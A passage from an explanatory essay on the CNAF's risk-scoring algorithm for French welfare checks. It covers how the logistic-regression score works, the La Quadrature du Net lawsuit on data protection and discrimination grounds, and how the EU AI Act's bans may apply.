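Levain's part in this work is hard to establish. In its January statement on the lawsuit against the algorithm, La Quadrature du Net (2026) quoted her colleague Bastien Le Querrec, who was also the named speaker in the 2024 press file. Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, an *avocat* at the Paris bar, signed the court briefs. The association published its response to the EU AI Act under its own name. As one of the association's two legal experts, Levain may have worked on either subject, but the arguments below come from the association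 and its allies.

### How the score works

The CAF pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month, largely based on what people declare about their income, work, housing and family. According to the CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the CAF find files to check by following up inconsistencies and reports from other bodies, drawing a random sample of 6,000 files a year, and using the risk score. Every month the scoring algorithm processes data on more than 32 million people and produces more than 13 million scores.

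The score led to 166,000 of the CAF's 31.5 million checks in 2024. That is less than 1%, because 92% of the checks were automatic corrections based on data from other organisations. The score accounted for 46% of on-site checks, which are much more intrusive. The CNAF says it is looking for mistakes rather than fraud, and only 7% of the checks prompted by the score ended in a finding of fraud.

The algorithm is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is an overpayment of at least €600 in total that has lasted at least six months. To build the version in use since January 2026, the CNAF took 12,000 files that its staff had chosen at random and checked. About 18% contained such an overpayment. The regression gives each characteristic of a household a weight, and the program adds the weights that apply to a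 constant and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(constant + sum of weights))

A score nearer 1 means a likelier overpayment, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2024) explained in *Application instituting proceedings*.

The 2026 version combines two models because the CAF now pre-fill many income declarations with data from employers and welfare bodies. A model with 17 variables covers the months before this change, and a model with 11 covers the months after it. The final score is an average over the last 24 months, weighted by the number of months in each period. The older model will no longer be used from March 2027.

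The CNAF publishes the weights as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds. Each weight in the formula is the natural logarithm of its odds ratio.

Take a single parent with a 20-year-old child and €900 a month in benefits. That includes €200 of the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low-paid workers. The parent's entitlement to the RSA, the minimum income benefit, has changed twice in two years. These are the published figures for the 11-variable model:

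| Characteristic | Odds ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A child over 19 in the household | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| Average benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Average *prime d'activité* of €150 to €250 a month | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Combined | 13.6 | 2.61 |

The parent's odds of a large overpayment are 13.6 times those of a household with an odds ratio of 1 on every variable. The CNAF's explanatory note does not give the constant, so these figures can be used to compare households but not to calculate a score. If the other household had a 5% risk, the parent's would be about 42%.

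Part of this difference comes from how the CNAF defined the outcome. The CNAF acknowledges that anyone who receives more than €200 a month is necessarily more likely to pass the €600 threshold, because a mistake about a larger benefit costs more. The definition therefore directs checks towards people who depend heavily on benefits, even if they fill in their forms as carefully as anyone else.

Another variable concerns people who correct the income figures that the CAF have filled in for them. Their odds rise by a factor of 2.9 if they have lowered the figure by more than €150 a month on average in at least two declarations and the specialised unit has not examined the corrections. In the CNAF's sample, 48% of such files contained a large overpayment. The other 52% would include people who were right to correct the figure.

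La Quadrature du Net's January statement lists low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits as factors that raise the score. This list does not entirely fit the 2026 version, which has no variable for disability benefits (the CNAF says it dropped out during statistical selection) and does not raise the score for a very low income in itself. But an income of at least twice the minimum wage cuts the odds by half or more, so poorer households still score higher by comparison.

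### The case before the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature du Net first had to find out how the algorithm worked. The commission that handles access to official documents gave an opinion on its request in December 2022, and the CNAF released parts of some older versions in March 2023. The association published its analysis that November. Two members of parliament also questioned the government. Saintoul (2023) asked about the technique in *Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF*, and Lepvraud asked in *Algorithme discriminatoire de la CAF* what the government would do to correct discrimination and compensate recipients.

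The association then asked the CNAF to abandon the algorithm, together with 14 other organisations including Amnesty International France, the disability group APF France handicap and the migrants' rights group Gisti. The CNAF did not reply, which under French law became a refusal on 16 September 2024. The organisations challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État on 15 October, in case no. 498440. Ten more had joined the case by January 2026, including the CGT trade union and the German group AlgorithmWatch. The association describes all 25 as plaintiffs, but the court papers list the ten newcomers as interveners.

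Their main data protection argument relies on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, about a German credit agency, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In *Mémoire en observations*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026) applied this ruling to the CNAF, arguing that calculating the score is the decision, and that this happens before any person opens a check.

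The CNAF replied that its staff decide whom to check and do not see the scores. They do work from lists ordered by score, but they also consider other information and plan their visits to reduce travel, so they can depart from the list. The applicants cited minutes of the CNAF's ethics committee from November 2025, which describe checks on the top 1% of scores as almost exhaustive. This is strong evidence that the score determines who is checked at the top of the list, but much weaker evidence about files further down.

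It is harder to say whether being selected for a check affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. The applicants argued that if the score had no significant effect on the opening of checks, it would be useless and therefore unnecessary under the GDPR. But an algorithm can choose files very effectively even if the check has little effect on the recipient. The applicants would do better to rely on what checks involve, especially home visits and possible demands for repayment.

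They also argue that the CNAF must prove that its algorithm is effective, and that the processing is disproportionate because the CNAF's own statistics show that other ways of selecting files work better. In tests between April and July 2025, the CNAF (2025) found that the new model identified large overpayments better than the 2018 one, but this doesn't show that scoring is necessary. The CNAF has promised to compare its results with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money, which would be a better test.

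### The dispute over discrimination

French law prohibits discrimination on 26 grounds, including sex, family situation, nationality and vulnerability due to economic situation. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on one of these grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

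The best evidence of a disadvantage comes from the CNAF itself. In October 2025 its statistics department compared households in the top 5% of scores to all recipients in 2024. Single parents, especially single mothers, were overrepresented in the top 5% under both the old and new models, as were households with an unemployed adult or a member from outside the EU. The coalition submitted the study in December with Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en réplique*.

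The differences remain even though the new model does not use sex or nationality. Other variables, such as the type and amount of benefit, can be closely related to sex and nationality.

According to its opponents' brief, the CNAF told the court that its study was neither reliable nor significant. The applicants answered that the study covered every recipient. They also calculated that the score had led to checks on about 1.9% of households in 2021, and inferred that nearly all of those people would be in the top 5% of scores. That inference is reasonable, though the study measured scores, not actual checks. Overrepresentation alone also doesn't show that the score is wrong about a group's risk. The legal issue is whether the CNAF can justify the extra checks.

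On direct discrimination, the CNAF argues that it needs information about income and family to calculate benefits. The applicants accept this but say it does not justify using the same information to choose whom to check. Their argument is strongest for economic vulnerability. The CNAF concedes that several variables reflect a household's economic situation, but defends them as necessary because most of the benefits at risk depend on income. It also says it excluded all variables corresponding to the other prohibited grounds, although the model still uses the age of a household's children.

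Some of the applicants' examples are weaker. They object that child maintenance multiplies the odds by 1.9, which they call discrimination based on family situation. But the factor is the same whether people declare that they receive maintenance or that they don't, and it is 1 only for households that this part of the declaration doesn't concern. The variable therefore seems to identify people who have to fill in that part more than it identifies separated parents.

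### The CNAF's changes and the Defender of Rights

The CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, told the ethics committee that a system based on declarations is exposed to mistakes and fraud, according to the minutes published by the CNAF (2025). He said fraud weakens the system at the expense of people who need benefits, and that some recipients are themselves victims of identity theft. The CNAF also maintains that its limited staff cannot check everyone and that random selection would, among other effects, mean more checks on households with no income, which have less to declare and so make fewer mistakes.

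In *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the CNAF presented the new version as more transparent. It published the source code on 15 January 2026. The applicants complained that the CNAF's court brief, five days later, still defended the secrecy of the code without mentioning the publication. They have now seen the new weights, but at the end of January they were still asking for those of the 2018 model, which was in use when they sued.

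The CNAF left recipients' addresses, their use of its website and the results of earlier checks out of the model. It trained the model on random checks and does not update it with the results of targeted ones. This avoids a feedback loop in which heavily checked groups produce more recorded errors and so attract more checks. It also planned, from March 2026, to leave at least 24 months between two checks prompted by the score, up from 12 or 18.

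Pre-filled income declarations should reduce mistakes. The CNAF (2026) reported that recipients approved 96% of them without asking for changes. But the reform may not reduce scoring, because the CNAF expects to move some of the staff time it saves to checks prompted by the score.

France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) sent observations to the court in October 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net, these confirmed that the algorithm was discriminatory. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (April 2026), the Défenseur examined welfare bodies' wider use of such methods. It accepted that these bodies may carry out checks, but criticised the imprecise justification for the unequal treatment that targeting algorithms cause and the inadequate evaluation of the algorithms' effects.

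The same report questioned the scale of the checks. It cited an official estimate of €14 billion in social fraud in 2025, including unpaid contributions by employers. Insured people accounted for about 36% of estimated fraud, and businesses and the self-employed for 52%. The report also warned that fear of being accused may discourage people from claiming benefits, and noted that 34% of those entitled to the RSA do not receive it.

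The written phase of the case was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring. It is unclear whether the hearing took place, and no ruling is known. Le Querrec has called for the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU for a Europe-wide decision. If the court accepts none of their arguments against the original refusal, the applicants want it to end the scheme from 1 January 2026 because of the new model.

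In a separate case announced on 12 November, La Quadrature du Net (2026) is challenging the French legislation that allows police and welfare bodies to exchange information about suspected benefit fraud, along with the agreements that are supposed to regulate those exchanges. It says police requests lead to several thousand CAF checks a year, and that a suspicion is enough. One former inspector told the association that colleagues regularly asked police contacts what their files contained about a recipient. The inspector also said that colleagues could note the number plates outside the home of someone who claimed to live alone and ask the police who owned the cars.

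### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, as Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025.

One of them forbids the police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, for instance with cameras that immediately compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Exceptions allow police to use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing such uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. In an emergency, police can start first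 and request approval within 24 hours.

The ban does not cover searches of stored images after the event, such as the facial recognition searches of the TAJ police file that Levain criticised in 2022. It also does not cover the Olympic cameras, whose software did not identify anyone.

When the Act was adopted, La Quadrature du Net published an article whose title, as cited by Charistakis (2025), called it a headlong rush into "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. The association considered the Act too favourable to industry and the police, with so many exemptions that it could not prevent harm. Even Agata Hidalgo, a representative of the start-up lobby France Digitale, acknowledged in a round table published by the law firm Orrick that there were ways to obtain exemptions from the bans.

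The Act's ban on social scoring covers AI that evaluates people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unrelated to the context the data came from, unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The CNAF's algorithm fits the first part of this definition fairly well, since it evaluates households on up to 24 months of data. But the CNAF calculates the score from data collected in administering benefits, and uses it to check those same benefits. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission accepts that welfare agencies may use relevant, lawfully collected data to estimate the risk of fraud, but objects to the use of characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality.

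The remaining question is whether the checks are unjustified or disproportionate, which is largely the same dispute as in the French lawsuit. The algorithm also may not be AI in the legal sense. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition exclude some established uses of logistic regression, and the CNAF describes AI projects as something it may add later. The ban could cover the CNAF, but the association's arguments under the GDPR and discrimination law are stronger.

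The Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and documentation. This category includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. An algorithm that only selects files for a human check is close to this description but doesn't clearly meet it.

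In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, without changing either ban. The European Parliament voted on the amending regulation in its session of 15 to 18 June 2026 (Conseil de l'Union européenne, *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements*, 2026). The stated purpose of the resulting text is to make the Act simpler to apply (Parlement européen et Conseil de l'Union européenne, *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689*, 2026).
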